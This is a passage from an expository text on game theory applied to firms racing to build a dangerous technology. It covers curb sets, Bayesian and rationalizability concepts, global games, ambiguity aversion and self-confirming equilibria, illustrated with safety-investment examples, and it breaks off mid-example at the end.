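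Basu and Weibull also consider a game with two strict equilibria, where each player prefers a different one. They find it plausible that players who cannot agree on either would settle on the set containing both pairs of strategies, although that set is not minimal. Something similar could happen in the three-level example. A may aim for Full while B, doubting this, stays at Some. A then gets 0 and B gets 2, though each has made a best reply to its own conjecture. The only curb set containing this outcome is the whole game. Basu and Weibull therefore treat minimal curb sets as useful benchmarks and do not claim that players will always end up in one.

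The definition does not explain how firms come to believe that their rivals will stay within a set, but the thresholds show how strong the evidence would have to be. Suppose a former employee of A tells B that A has already committed to Full, and B cannot check the story. If B gives the story a 55% chance of being true, Full is B's only best reply, whatever A would do otherwise. If B puts the chance of Full at 35%, it will choose None or Some. Between 40% and 50%, its choice depends on how it divides the remaining probability between the two lower levels.

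## Not knowing a rival's costs, capability or aims

B can judge whether A has really committed to Full by asking whether Full would be worthwhile for A, but only if B knows A's payoffs. Under payoff uncertainty, B does not know them and may also be unsure what A believes about B's payoffs. A's choice depends on that belief.

### Types, priors and Bayesian equilibrium

A full description of this uncertainty would list what each firm believes about the payoffs, what it believes about its rival's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on without end. Game theorists call this a belief hierarchy. In 1967, John Harsanyi introduced a shorter description in which each firm has a type, consisting of its private information about payoffs and a probability distribution over its rival's types. The rival's types include distributions too, so the list of types determines the whole hierarchy. The types have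 a common prior if every type's beliefs come from the same probability distribution over all combinations of types, updated only on the firm's own type.

Suppose each firm in the contest example has either a volatile or a stable technology. If a firm wins after putting a share *x* of its budget into speed, a volatile technology causes a disaster with probability *x*, as before, and a stable one with probability *x*/2. Each firm knows only its own technology, but both know that a separate coin toss decided each one, so the common prior gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations.

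A Bayesian Nash equilibrium assigns a choice to every type so that no type could do better with another choice. Let *p*(*r*|*q*) be the probability that a firm of type *q* gives to its rival's being type *r*, and let *σ*(*r*) be what a rival of type *r* chooses. Type *q*'s choice must then be an *s* for which

Σᵣ *p*(*r*|*q*) *u*(*s*, *σ*(*r*); *q*)

is as large as possible, where *u*(*s*, *t*; *q*) is type *q*'s payoff from *s* when its rival chooses *t*. In the contest, a volatile firm puts about 0.36 of its budget into speed in equilibrium and a stable firm about 0.60. Two firms that knew they were both volatile would choose 0.33, so the mere possibility of a stable, faster rival makes a volatile firm hurry. Two firms that knew they were both stable would choose 0.67. Telling both firms which technology the other has would change the overall probability of disaster by less than half a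 percentage point here, although some models of the AI race find larger effects when firms' capabilities are private.

*Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2008) explains that a Bayesian equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which every type is a separate player. With finitely many types and choices, Nash's theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. In the contest with its minimum speed, the 1952 theorem for continuous games guarantees one in pure strategies.

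The concept requires more of firms than Nash equilibrium does. A volatile firm has to know that a stable rival would choose 0.60 and a volatile rival 0.36, even though it cannot see its only rival's budget. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, point out that most applications give each firm exactly one type for each piece of private information about payoffs. In equilibrium, it is then common knowledge what each firm would do given its information, so little genuine strategic uncertainty remains.

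Firms may not share a common prior about an unprecedented danger, and assuming that they share one about a rival's aims is no easier to justify. How much a rival's founders care about safety was not drawn from a known probability distribution, so a modeller who assumes it was is inventing part of what the firms believe.

### Keeping the types but not the equilibrium

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) drops the requirement that firms know what each type would do. The method starts with every choice for every type and deletes choices in rounds. A choice survives for a type if it is a best reply to some joint belief about the rival's type, the rival's choice and any facts about payoffs that neither firm knows. This belief must match the probabilities that the type already assigns to the rival's types and the unknown facts, and it must assign zero probability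 to any choice already deleted for that type of rival.

In the contest with two technologies and a minimum speed of 0.01, deletion leaves only the equilibrium speeds, 0.36 and 0.60. The firms can work these out from the prior and common belief in rationality, without knowing each other's plans.

"Interim" means that each type forms its own conjecture after learning its private information. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, one plan is best for a player only if she thinks her rival is at least 2/3 likely to go left, and another only if she thinks he is at least 2/3 likely to go right. If she had to settle on one conjecture before learning her type, she could not plan to use the first for one type and the second for the other. If her types form their conjectures separately, she can, and her rival can expect her to do so.

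"Correlated" means that a firm may believe its rival's choice is linked to facts the rival does not know. Suppose neither firm knows whether a technology is dangerous, and both put the probability at 1/2. B earns the same whether or not it invests in safety. A can take a project worth 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if B invests when the technology is dangerous or does not invest when it is safe, and 0 otherwise. If A must treat B's choice as independent of the danger, the gamble is worth 0.5. If correlation is allowed, A may believe that B's choice will probably match the danger, and the gamble can then be worth as much as 1.

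This example is adapted from Dekel and colleagues, who defend such beliefs by treating nature as another player. If A doesn't know what will determine B's choice, it can believe that the choice is correlated with other things it doesn't know. They admit that this can have surprising consequences. In another of their examples, two players can bet on an event that both consider 50% likely. Placing a bet costs 1, and if both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. Any bet reduces the players' combined payoff, but betting is still rationalizable for both because each can believe that its opponent will bet only when the opponent is going to lose.

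Allowing correlation has the advantage that the prediction depends only on the firms' belief hierarchies, not on how the modeller writes down the types. If A in the first example must treat B's choice as independent of the danger given B's type, the modeller can change the prediction by splitting each firm's single type into two with identical hierarchies. With suitable probabilities for these types, the gamble becomes worth 2/3, so A can justify it. Dekel and colleagues prove that no such splitting affects their solution, which allows correlation, and that this solution contains exactly the choices compatible with common belief in rationality and in the description of the types.

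### Adding only the beliefs one can defend

When a modeller knows too little to write down any types, Battigalli and Siniscalchi allow the modeller to restrict the firms' beliefs about a rival's payoffs, its conduct or both, and leave everything else open. The firms must commonly believe that the restrictions hold. The modeller then deletes choices as before, except that only conjectures that meet the restrictions can justify a choice.

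With no restrictions, and again given the minimum speed, a volatile firm in the contest can justify speeds from 0.33 to 0.39 and a stable firm speeds from 0.55 to 0.67. The assumption about the coin tosses therefore narrowed the prediction only slightly.

A restriction on conduct can have a larger effect. Suppose that both firms in the three-level example have published a policy of making at least some safety investment, and each is certain that the other spends at least what its policy says. Without the policies, common belief in rationality rules out nothing. With them, the firms can reason as follows:

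- A would choose None only if it thought B at least as likely to choose None as Some. It is certain that B will not choose None, so it is left with Some and Full.
- B wants to differ from A at the lower levels, and it is certain that A will not choose None. It would therefore never choose Some, which leaves it with None and Full.
- A works out that B will not choose Some. B's policy rules out None, so A expects Full and chooses Full itself.
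- B works this out and chooses Full too.

One published policy would be enough if the other firm is certain of it and this certainty is common belief. If both firms publish policies, the result follows even without certainty, as long as it is common belief that each firm is more than 70% confident that the other spends at least Some.

The same standard failed the test for a closed set, and B would still be tempted to break it if B expected A to choose Some. The argument works only because A trusts B's policy despite this temptation.

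In the contest, some policies contradict common belief in rationality, and the method then leaves no solution. Suppose both firms promise to put at least 80% of their budgets into safety, so each is certain that the other's speed is at most 0.2. After two rounds of deletion, only speeds between 0.22 and 0.29 remain. A firm cannot believe that its rival's speed is both in this range and at most 0.2, so the third round deletes every remaining speed. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that in finite games a solution always remains if the restrictions on beliefs concern only rivals' payoffs.

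They also prove that, in simultaneous-move games, the surviving choices are exactly those that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, provided at least one choice survives for every kind of firm. A modeller can therefore use deletion to find the results of every possible list of types, without writing down any list. These equilibria need not have a common prior.

One of their examples concerns two authors of unknown ability but applies equally to two laboratories of unknown capability. The first laboratory can propose a joint project, at a small cost, and the second can accept or refuse. A laboratory that works alone earns an amount equal to its capability. In a joint project, each earns the average of the two capabilities plus half of a small bonus. The bonus is too small to attract a laboratory that is certain its partner is less capable. Half of the bonus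 is also less than the cost of proposing, so a laboratory that proposes to an equally capable one ends up worse off than if it had worked alone.

A laboratory with the highest possible capability never proposes joint work, because no partner can be more capable. A potential partner with the highest possible capability therefore knows that every proposal comes from a weaker laboratory, and refuses. A proposer one level down then cannot find a better partner who would accept, so it doesn't propose either. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so joint work is impossible even if the whole bonus exceeds the cost of proposing. This conclusion holds however capability is distributed.

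### When a small doubt about payoffs settles the matter

Payoff uncertainty can also make a prediction sharper. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with a game that Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) restate in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Applied to a safety race, a firm that invests in safety gets *t* if its rival also invests and *t* − 1 if the rival does not, while a firm that cuts safety gets 0. If both firms know that *t* is between 0 and 1, the game has two strict equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both cut.

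Now suppose each firm sees only a private signal, equal to *t* plus a small error. Such games are called global games. For example, suppose *t* is equally likely to take any value in a wide range, and each error is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. A firm's best estimate of *t* is then its own signal, and it thinks its rival's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

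A firm with a signal below 0 cuts safety whatever its rival does, because investing has a negative expected payoff even if the rival invests. A firm with a signal of 0.05 assigns a probability of 0.28 to its rival having a signal below 0 and therefore cutting. Its expected payoff from investing is at most 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so it cuts too. The same is true of every signal up to 0.107. Firms just above that limit then face a higher probability that their rival cuts, so they cut as well and the limit rises again. From the other end, a firm with a signal above 1 always invests, so firms with slightly lower signals invest too.

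| Rounds of deletion | A firm cuts if its signal is below | A firm invests if its signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Without end | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower limit must rise to at least 1/2. Suppose all firms with signals below *k* cut. A firm whose signal is exactly *k* thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's signal is below *k*, so it can expect at most *k* − 1/2 from investing. If *k* is less than 1/2, this is negative, and firms with signals slightly above *k* cut too. By the same argument, the upper limit must fall to 1/2. A firm therefore invests if its signal is above 1/2 and cuts if it is below.

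A firm with a signal of 0.35 cuts even though it is certain that *t* is positive and that its rival knows this. Its rival's signal could be as low as 0.15, and a rival with that signal would think that the firm's own signal might be −0.05, in which case the firm would certainly cut. Both firms would prefer that both invest, but neither can rule out the doubts that lead to cutting. Smaller signal errors do not help, because they leave the threshold at 1/2 and only add rounds of reasoning. With errors a tenth as large, the firms need about 80 rounds to get as far as they got in ten.

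A very informative public report on the dangers of a technology could bring back several equilibria. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, describes a version with many players, in which *t* and the errors are normally distributed, and gives a formula from Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin for how accurate private signals must be for there to be only one equilibrium. If public information leaves a standard deviation of 0.1 in *t*, the standard deviation of the private errors must be below about 0.034. Ui's own results concern signals of unknown quality, which a firm cannot sum up in one probability distribution.

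Even where there is only one equilibrium, a public report can determine which one it is. Weinstein and Yildiz use another result by Morris and Shin, in which public and private signals both become more accurate, but private ones faster. If the public signal is high enough, firms invest even when *t* is well below 1/2, and if it is low enough, they cut even when *t* is well above 1/2. Although private signals are more informative about *t*, a firm can better predict what its rival will do from the public signal.

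### Any rationalizable choice can become the only one

These opposite results are instances of a general theorem by Weinstein and Yildiz. The theorem assumes finitely many choices and richness, which means that every choice is strictly dominant for some payoffs that are possible in the model. If a choice is interim correlated rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then for any finite order of beliefs there is another type whose beliefs are almost the same as the first type's up to that order and for whom this choice is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only rationalizable choice if the second type's beliefs also change slightly.

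Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 shows how this can happen. Suppose *t* is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only firm A sees which. If *t* is 0.4, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

If A sees −0.4, it cuts safety. If B receives nothing, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that A saw −0.4, so it cuts too. If A sends one message and hears nothing back, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that B never received it and will cut. Investing is then worth at most 0.4 − 2/3, so A also cuts. The same argument applies after any number of messages. After twenty, each firm knows that *t* is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but both still cut. If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, the same kind of argument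 makes both firms invest after any number of messages, so their choice when *t* is 0.4 depends on a value that both know is not the true one.

The construction also works in the three-level example, where a chain of beliefs that repeats forever can justify A's choice of None. Suppose we follow this chain for a thousand steps, then replace the next firm with one whose payoffs make its choice dominant. That firm has only one rationalizable choice, so the firm that expects this choice has only one best reply, and so on back to A, which must choose None. A's beliefs about payoffs have changed only at about the thousandth level. The same method could make Some or Full A's only rationalizable choice.

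This is a problem for rules that select among equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme used their result to argue for the equilibrium that is less risky for a firm that thinks its rival equally likely to choose either action. Others prefer the equilibrium that gives both firms the most, which would be (Full, Full) in the three-level example. Weinstein and Yildiz show that, if small changes in higher-order beliefs are possible, a prediction based on any such rule is reliable only if it holds for every rationalizable choice, so the rule adds nothing to rationalizability. In the three-level example, no prediction about either firm's safety level meets this condition.

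### Which changes in belief are plausible?

One reply is that the altered models may look similar to the original only from a firm's present point of view. In the e-mail game, *t* had a 50% chance of being −0.4 before anyone learned anything, which is far from common knowledge that it is 0.4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a model as close only if its prior gives a probability near 1 to the original payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, under this stricter definition, a nearby model can still make cutting the only choice at 0.4, but none can do this for investing. The earlier robustness results for *p*-dominant equilibria use the same definition. Weinstein and Yildiz respond that it suits situations with a real earlier stage, at which the firms knew the odds. Firms that are unsure of the aims of a rival's managers were never at such a stage.

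A second reply is that richness is often an unnecessarily demanding test, because it in effect gives up all common knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013) makes this point in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*. In the global game, if it is common knowledge between the firms that *t* lies between 0 and 1, no signal makes either choice dominant, so deletion never begins and both strict equilibria survive. Richness is fairly easy to accept in a race to build a dangerous technology, though, because a firm can imagine a rival so frightened of disaster that it would invest fully whatever others did, and another so dismissive of the risk that it would never invest.

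Restricting what the altered types can believe does not always limit the damage either. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, prove a similar result for repeated games, which holds even if the altered types treat the structure of the payoffs and the rate at which players discount the future as common knowledge.

The beliefs the construction requires are much harder to accept than richness. Managers may have a view of how a rival judges the danger, and perhaps of how the rival thinks they judge it, but hardly anyone has a view at the thousandth level. Shi and Naumov mention a model of limited reasoning in which each person assumes that everyone else reasons fewer steps than they do, so every chain of beliefs is finite. A change at the thousandth level would not affect such firms, but they would not complete the deletions in the global game either. After three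 rounds, they would know only to cut safety when their signal is below 0.19 and to invest when it is above 0.81. Between those values, they would still have to guess what their rival will do.

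## When a firm cannot put a probability on its rival's choice

A firm may have no basis for putting a probability on its rival's choice. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat this situation differently from ordinary risk. In one of his thought experiments, one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe the usual result: people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn. No single probability can explain this. If black had less than an even chance in the second urn, red would have more, and people should prefer to bet on red there.

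Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a set of them, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the set. Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, quotes Ellsberg's report that some sophisticated people kept these preferences after thinking them over. In later studies, people typically gave up 10–20% of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds. In the only experiments on games that Klibanoff knew of, 40–65% of subjects showed some aversion to unknown odds, often modest.

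A rival's hidden safety budget resembles the second urn. Suppose one of A's analysts puts the chance that B will choose Full at 0.3 and another at 0.7. A could average the two only if it had a view on how far to trust each analyst. Another reason to avoid a single probability, given by Rothe in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games*, is that the rival may not be rational.

### The worst case over a set of conjectures

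Let *C* be the set of conjectures that a firm considers possible. Under maxmin expected utility, the firm makes the choice *s* for which

min Σₜ *p*(*t*) *u*(*s*, *t*), taken over all *p* in *C*,

is as large as possible. If *C* contains one conjecture, this is an ordinary best reply. If *C* contains every conjecture, the firm simply looks for the choice with the best worst payoff.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The standard theory assumes that if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option never reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff, because other mixtures can hedge against uncertainty. They also assume that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

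In the three-level example, suppose A thinks the chance that B will choose Full is between 0.3 and 0.7, and has no view on how the rest is split between None and Some.

| A's choice | Worst conjecture about B | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% Full, 70% Some | 1.3 |
| Some | 30% Full, 70% None | 1.3 |
| Full | 30% Full, any division of the rest | 1.5 |
| Coin toss between None and Some | All equally bad | 2 |

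A picks Full over None and Some. A firm with a single conjecture would choose Full only if it thought its rival at least 40% likely to do the same, but for A a lower limit just above 25% on that probability is enough. Not knowing how the remaining probability divides between the rival's None and Some makes those two levels less attractive to A. It doesn't affect Full, because A's payoff from Full is 0 whether the rival chooses None or Some.

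A could have trouble defending Full to a sceptical board member. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes an option that is at least as good under every probability in the set from one that is at least as good in the worst case. Full is better than None only by the worst-case standard. If B is 30% likely to choose Full and 70% likely to choose None, A would get 2.7 from None and 1.5 from Full. Full would meet the first standard only if every probability in the set made B at least 50% likely to choose Full.

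### Does a coin toss protect the firm?

The coin toss guarantees 2, which is more than Full does, so A's safety investment depends on whether randomising counts as a hedge.

The case for counting this hedge goes back to Howard Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg. If you draw a ball from the second urn without looking at it, then toss a coin to decide which colour to name, your chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. Similarly, if B has already fixed its budget when A tosses its coin, A's expected payoff is 2 whether B chose None, Some or Full. Klibanoff finds Raiffa's argument compelling and lets players hedge in this way.

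Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, excludes randomising, partly because many people doubt that anyone decides by tossing coins. Following Kin Chung Lo, he also points out that the value of the toss depends on how the player pictures it. If A imagines the coin landing first, A faces the worst case for whichever choice results, None or Some. Each is worth 1.3 in its worst case, so the toss is worth 1.3 too.

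The disagreement is about whether A considers the worst case before or after the coin lands. If A considers it before, it may want to toss again once the coin has landed on None. Klibanoff replies that a preference for the toss can include a willingness to accept its result, and that a player could commit by giving instructions to an agent. To hedge, A must also actually toss the coin, because a mixture that exists only in B's beliefs about A does not protect A.

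Even where randomising can help, it does not always do so. Klibanoff shows that a mixture of two choices cannot beat both of them if the same conjecture is the worst case for each. None and Some have different worst cases, so mixing them helps. None and Full have the same worst case, in which B is 30% likely to choose Full and 70% likely to choose Some, so A gains nothing by mixing them.

### Equilibrium under ambiguity

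In Klibanoff's equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a set of conjectures about what the others will do. The set must contain what the others actually do, and the strategy must be best by the maxmin rule, meaning that it maximises the player's lowest expected payoff across the set. If every set contains a single conjecture, this is Nash equilibrium, so Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of Klibanoff's kind. Players maximise their worst payoffs when their sets contain all conjectures.

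If each firm puts the probability that the other chooses Full between 0.3 and 0.7, these beliefs cannot be part of an equilibrium, because each range must contain the true probability. If the firms can randomise, both would do so between None and Some, and the true probability of Full would be 0. If they cannot, both would choose Full, and the probability would be 1. A range of 0.45 to 1 does support an equilibrium in which both choose Full, since Full then guarantees an expected payoff of 2.25.

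*Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) describes beliefs with a capacity, which assigns weights to events as a probability does, but the weights need not add up. A's range corresponds to a weight of 0.3 on Full, 0.3 on "None or Some", and 0 on None and on Some separately. The missing weight represents ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this approach agrees with the maxmin rule for capacities of a suitable shape.

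In Dow and Werlang's equilibrium, the choices in the support of each firm's belief about its rival must be best replies to the rival's own belief. Suppose each firm assigns weight *w* to its rival choosing Full and leaves the rest unassigned. Full is worth 5*w* and each lower level is worth 1 + *w*, so both firms can choose Full in equilibrium without randomizing if *w* is at least 0.25. If each firm instead splits the weight *w* evenly between None and Some, those two levels are best replies for any *w*. Dow and Werlang prove that two-player games have an equilibrium for any degree of uncertainty aversion.

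Eichberger and Kelsey (1994), in *Non-Additive Beliefs and Game Theory*, also prove that these equilibria exist for two players, and show that for simple capacities they approach Nash equilibria as the uncertainty vanishes. *Non-additive beliefs and strategic equilibria* (2001) extends the concept to any number of players. Dominiak and Eichberger (2016) allow players to respond to ambiguity with optimism as well as pessimism, and prove that equilibria exist in finite games with any number of players.

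An equilibrium under ambiguity can include choices that are not rationalizable. In one of Klibanoff's examples, the first player has a strictly dominant action. The second player's best reply to that action gives a payoff of 2 if the first player uses it and -100 if not, while an alternative gives 0 and 4 in the same two cases. The second player can choose the alternative if its set of beliefs includes even a 1 in 53 chance that the first player won't use the dominant action. This is an equilibrium because the set also includes the correct belief that the first player will use it, but common belief in rationality would rule it out.

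### Rationalizability without a single conjecture

Epstein keeps the assumption of common belief in rationality but changes what "rational" means. A modeller specifies which preferences the firms may have, such as all maxmin preferences. The modeller then deletes choices in rounds as before, but keeps any choice that is best under at least one of these preferences.

In finite games, at least one choice survives if the permitted class contains a suitable preference for every set of rival choices that may remain. Epstein proves that the surviving choices are exactly those consistent with this kind of rationality and common knowledge of it. The proof relies on *Beliefs about Beliefs without Probabilities* (Epstein and Wang, 1996), which replaces the usual hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with a hierarchy of preferences.

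The maxmin rule can enlarge the set of predicted choices. Ordinary rationalizability excludes the token safety programme, which gives A 1.5 whatever B does. But if A considers every conjecture about B possible and does not randomise, the token programme is its best choice, because None and Some guarantee only 1 and Full guarantees 0. If A can hedge by randomising, the token programme is excluded again. Klibanoff proves that, with randomising, the maxmin rule leaves exactly the strategies that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

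Epstein also considers a middle case, in which a firm puts weight 1 − ε on a benchmark conjecture about its rival's choice and allows anything with the remaining weight ε. The token programme is then rationalizable only when ε is at least 0.5, so a firm with a fairly good idea of its rival's plans would not choose it.

### Regret and compromise

The maxmin rule ignores what a firm could have gained. If A's range ran from 0.3 to 0.9 instead of from 0.3 to 0.7, it would make the same choice. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, accounts for these gains. A choice's regret under a conjecture is the best expected payoff available under that conjecture minus the choice's own expected payoff. The firm picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret.

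With the original range, the largest regret is 1.2 for Full, 1.5 for the coin toss, and 1.8 for None and for Some. Full therefore ranks above the coin toss, the reverse of the maxmin ranking, because a firm that tosses the coin falls well short of the best available payoff if B is 70% likely to choose Full. A firm that can use any mixture can reduce its largest regret to 0.9 by choosing Full 40% of the time and None and Some 30% each.

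There are different ways to apply regret to a rival's conduct. Peter Linhart and Roy Radner treated other players' behaviour as a move of nature, which turns the game into an individual decision (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2021, *Compromise, Don't Optimize*). Ludovic Renou and Karl Schlag later studied partial strategic uncertainty, which is closer to A's position because A has some idea of what B will do.

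Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's perfect compromise equilibrium is for players who know each other's strategies but not the facts on which those strategies depend. Suppose A knows that a frightened B would choose Full and a dismissive B would choose None, but cannot say which B is more likely. A's best compromise is to choose Full and None with probability 1/2 each, which leaves it 1.5 short of the best payoff in either case. Under the maxmin rule without randomising, A would choose None, which gives a payoff of at least 2. Perfect compromise equilibrium generalises perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the version of Bayesian equilibrium for multi-stage games, and Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that one exists in every finite game. Players must still know what each kind of rival would do, so the concept deals with payoff uncertainty better than with strategic uncertainty.

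They prefer compromise partly because the maxmin rule can make firms far too cautious. For example, when firms compete on price and do not know a rival's costs, the rule leads them to shut down.

### Evidence of unknown quality

Ambiguity about a technology can also create ambiguity about what rivals will do. In an example from Ui, adapted here to safety, many firms decide whether to adopt a costly safety standard. The standard is technically sound with probability 1/2, and it succeeds only if it is sound and more than two-thirds of firms adopt it. An adopter gets 2 if the standard succeeds and −1 if it fails, while a firm that refuses gets 0. Without further information, there are two equilibria, one in which all firms adopt and one in which none does.

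Now each firm privately tests the standard. The test is correct with probability *p*, but firms know only that *p* is between 1/2 and 1.

- A firm with a bad result considers the possibility that *p* is 1. The standard would then certainly be unsound, so the firm refuses.
- A firm with a good result considers the possibility that *p* is 1/2. Half the other firms would then have bad results and refuse. Too few would be left for the standard to succeed, so this firm refuses as well.

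Refusing is the only rationalizable strategy. If firms knew that *p* was 1/2, they could all adopt in equilibrium, and if they knew it was 1, they could all adopt after a good result. This conclusion holds only if firms are severely pessimistic, treating bad news as infallible and good news as worthless.

Ui's general result is that ambiguity about the quality of signals makes players choose a "safe" action, meaning one with a constant payoff, more often. In the global game between firms that invest in safety or cut it, cutting always has a payoff of 0, so it is the safe action, and ambiguous signals would lead more firms to cut. When the quality of signals is known, less precise signals can instead make firms invest more often. This happens if *t*, the benefit of investing when others do too, is above 1/2 on average and there is still only one equilibrium. Ui cites a laboratory experiment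 with a two-player global game whose data support the effect of ambiguity.

### Where caution leads

Firms that prepare for the worst may not invest more in safety, because the worst case for a firm need not be the most dangerous one for everybody else. Ui finds that ambiguous news makes a currency crisis less likely, because the safe choice for speculators is not to attack, and a debt crisis more likely, because the safe choice for lenders is not to renew their loans. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, find that pessimism raises prices when firms compete on quantity and lowers them when firms compete on price, whereas Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that firms that compromise over unknown demand or costs respond to greater ambiguity by competing harder when they compete on quantity and less hard when they compete on price.

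In the contest example, a firm that is cautious about its rival chooses a higher speed. Whatever speed a firm chooses, its payoff falls as its rival gets faster, so the worst case is always the fastest rival it considers possible. A firm that can tell only that its rival's speed is between 0.2 and 0.5 will choose 0.37, while an optimist who expected 0.2 would choose 0.29. If both firms follow the maxmin rule and neither rules out any speed, both choose 0.41, and the probability of disaster rises from 33% to 41%. Common belief in rationality would prevent this increase, because the rounds of deletion would again leave only a speed of 1/3.

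Full was the cautious choice for A in the three-level example only because A was sure that B would choose Full with a probability of at least 0.3. If that lower limit were below 0.25, None and Some would guarantee A more than Full would.

The direction can also depend on payoffs that A's own choice does not affect. Suppose A gets an extra 2 whenever B chooses None, whatever A does, because some customers leave a careless rival. This cannot change A's best reply to any single conjecture. But with the range of 0.3 to 0.7, and without coin tosses, Some now guarantees 2.3, compared with 1.5 for Full and 1.3 for None, so A drops from Full to Some. To predict A's choice, a regulator would have to know how much A gains or loses from B's conduct, as well as how A's own options compare.

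Ambiguity about the technology can have the opposite effect from ambiguity about the rival. Suppose a firm in the contest expects its rival to choose a speed of 1/3 but does not know whether its own technology is volatile or stable. The volatile technology is the worst case at every speed, so the firm chooses 0.33. It would choose 0.55 if it knew its technology was stable.

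## Hidden choices over time: uncorrected beliefs and slow detection

A firm that begins a race with a mistaken belief about its rival's safety spending may correct it as results come in, if the results depend on that spending. Nash equilibrium assumes that no such mistakes remain. A weaker assumption is that nothing a firm observes contradicts its belief.

### Mistakes that nothing corrects

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine based a solution concept, self-confirming equilibrium, on this weaker assumption in 1993. Each player makes a best reply to beliefs that are correct about every move the player sees but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise.

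Suppose A in the three-level example chooses openly and B then replies. B would answer Full with Full, but A believes B would answer it with None. A therefore expects 0 from Full and 1 from either None or Some, because it expects B to answer each of those two with the other. A chooses None, B replies with Some, and A gets the 1 it expected. Since A never tries Full, it never finds out that Full would have given it 5. A Nash equilibrium can have the same outcome, but only if B really would answer Full with None, against its own interest.

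With three or more firms, such mistakes can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to follow a safety standard. If their chip supplier, C, learns that one of them has broken it, C will stop serving one of them, but it cannot tell which one broke it. Each firm would break the standard unless it thought C was more than 50% likely to cut it off. A thinks C would cut off A, and B thinks C would cut off B, so both comply and C never has to act. In a Nash equilibrium, A and B would share one view of what C would do. Since C would cut off only one firm, they could not both think their own chance of being cut off was above 50%, and at least one would break the standard.

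When budgets are hidden, a firm can also be wrong about what its rival is doing now. Let *m*(*s*, *t*) be whatever A observes after it chooses *s* and B chooses *t*. The pair (*s*\*, *t*\*) is a conjectural equilibrium if *s*\* is a best reply to a conjecture that gives positive probability only to choices *t* for which

*m*(*s*\*, *t*) = *m*(*s*\*, *t*\*),

and the same is true of B. Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky added a further requirement in 1994. In their rationalizable conjectural equilibrium, it is common belief that every firm makes a best reply to a conjecture that fits what it has observed.

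Suppose both firms in the three-level example choose None. A correctly believes that B has chosen None. B believes that A has chosen Some, to which None is the best reply. If B learns nothing about A's choice or about its own payoff, it can keep this belief for as long as the race lasts. But if B sees that its payoff is 1 instead of the 3 it expected, it can work out that A chose None, because B's choice of None would have earned 3 against Some and 2 against Full. B then prefers Some.

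| What each firm learns | Combinations of choices that can last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All nine |
| Whether its rival chose Full | Full for both; any combination of None and Some |
| Its own payoff | Full for both |

The middle row might describe an industry with a certificate that only full safety investment can earn. The combinations left in that row are exactly those in the two minimal curb sets. In the last row, a firm at None or Some can infer its rival's choice from its own payoff, and a firm that gets 0 at Full knows that its rival did not also choose Full. Payoffs then rule out as much as an inspector's report would. However, they need not lead the firms to Full, because A and B may keep switching between the lower levels in response to each other.

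A real firm's revenue is a rough guide to its payoff. Revenue depends on many things besides a rival's safety spending, and the firm cannot observe the part of its payoff that reflects the danger until a disaster happens.

In the contest example with its minimum speed, firms that learn nothing could settle on any speeds between 0.090 and 0.414 in a conjectural equilibrium. Rubinstein and Wolinsky's extra requirement, common belief in rationality, leaves only 1/3, although neither firm has seen anything of the other's budget.

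### Commitment and slightly faulty reports

A firm that invests early may hope that reports of its investment will influence its rival. Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even a slight chance of error in such a report can eliminate this influence. His argument applies to the invented race below, where A chooses first and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B: Careful | B: Hasty |
|---|---|---|
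| **A: Careful** | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A: Hasty** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and B wants to match A. If B could see A's choice, A would be careful, because B would be careful too and A would get 4 instead of 2.

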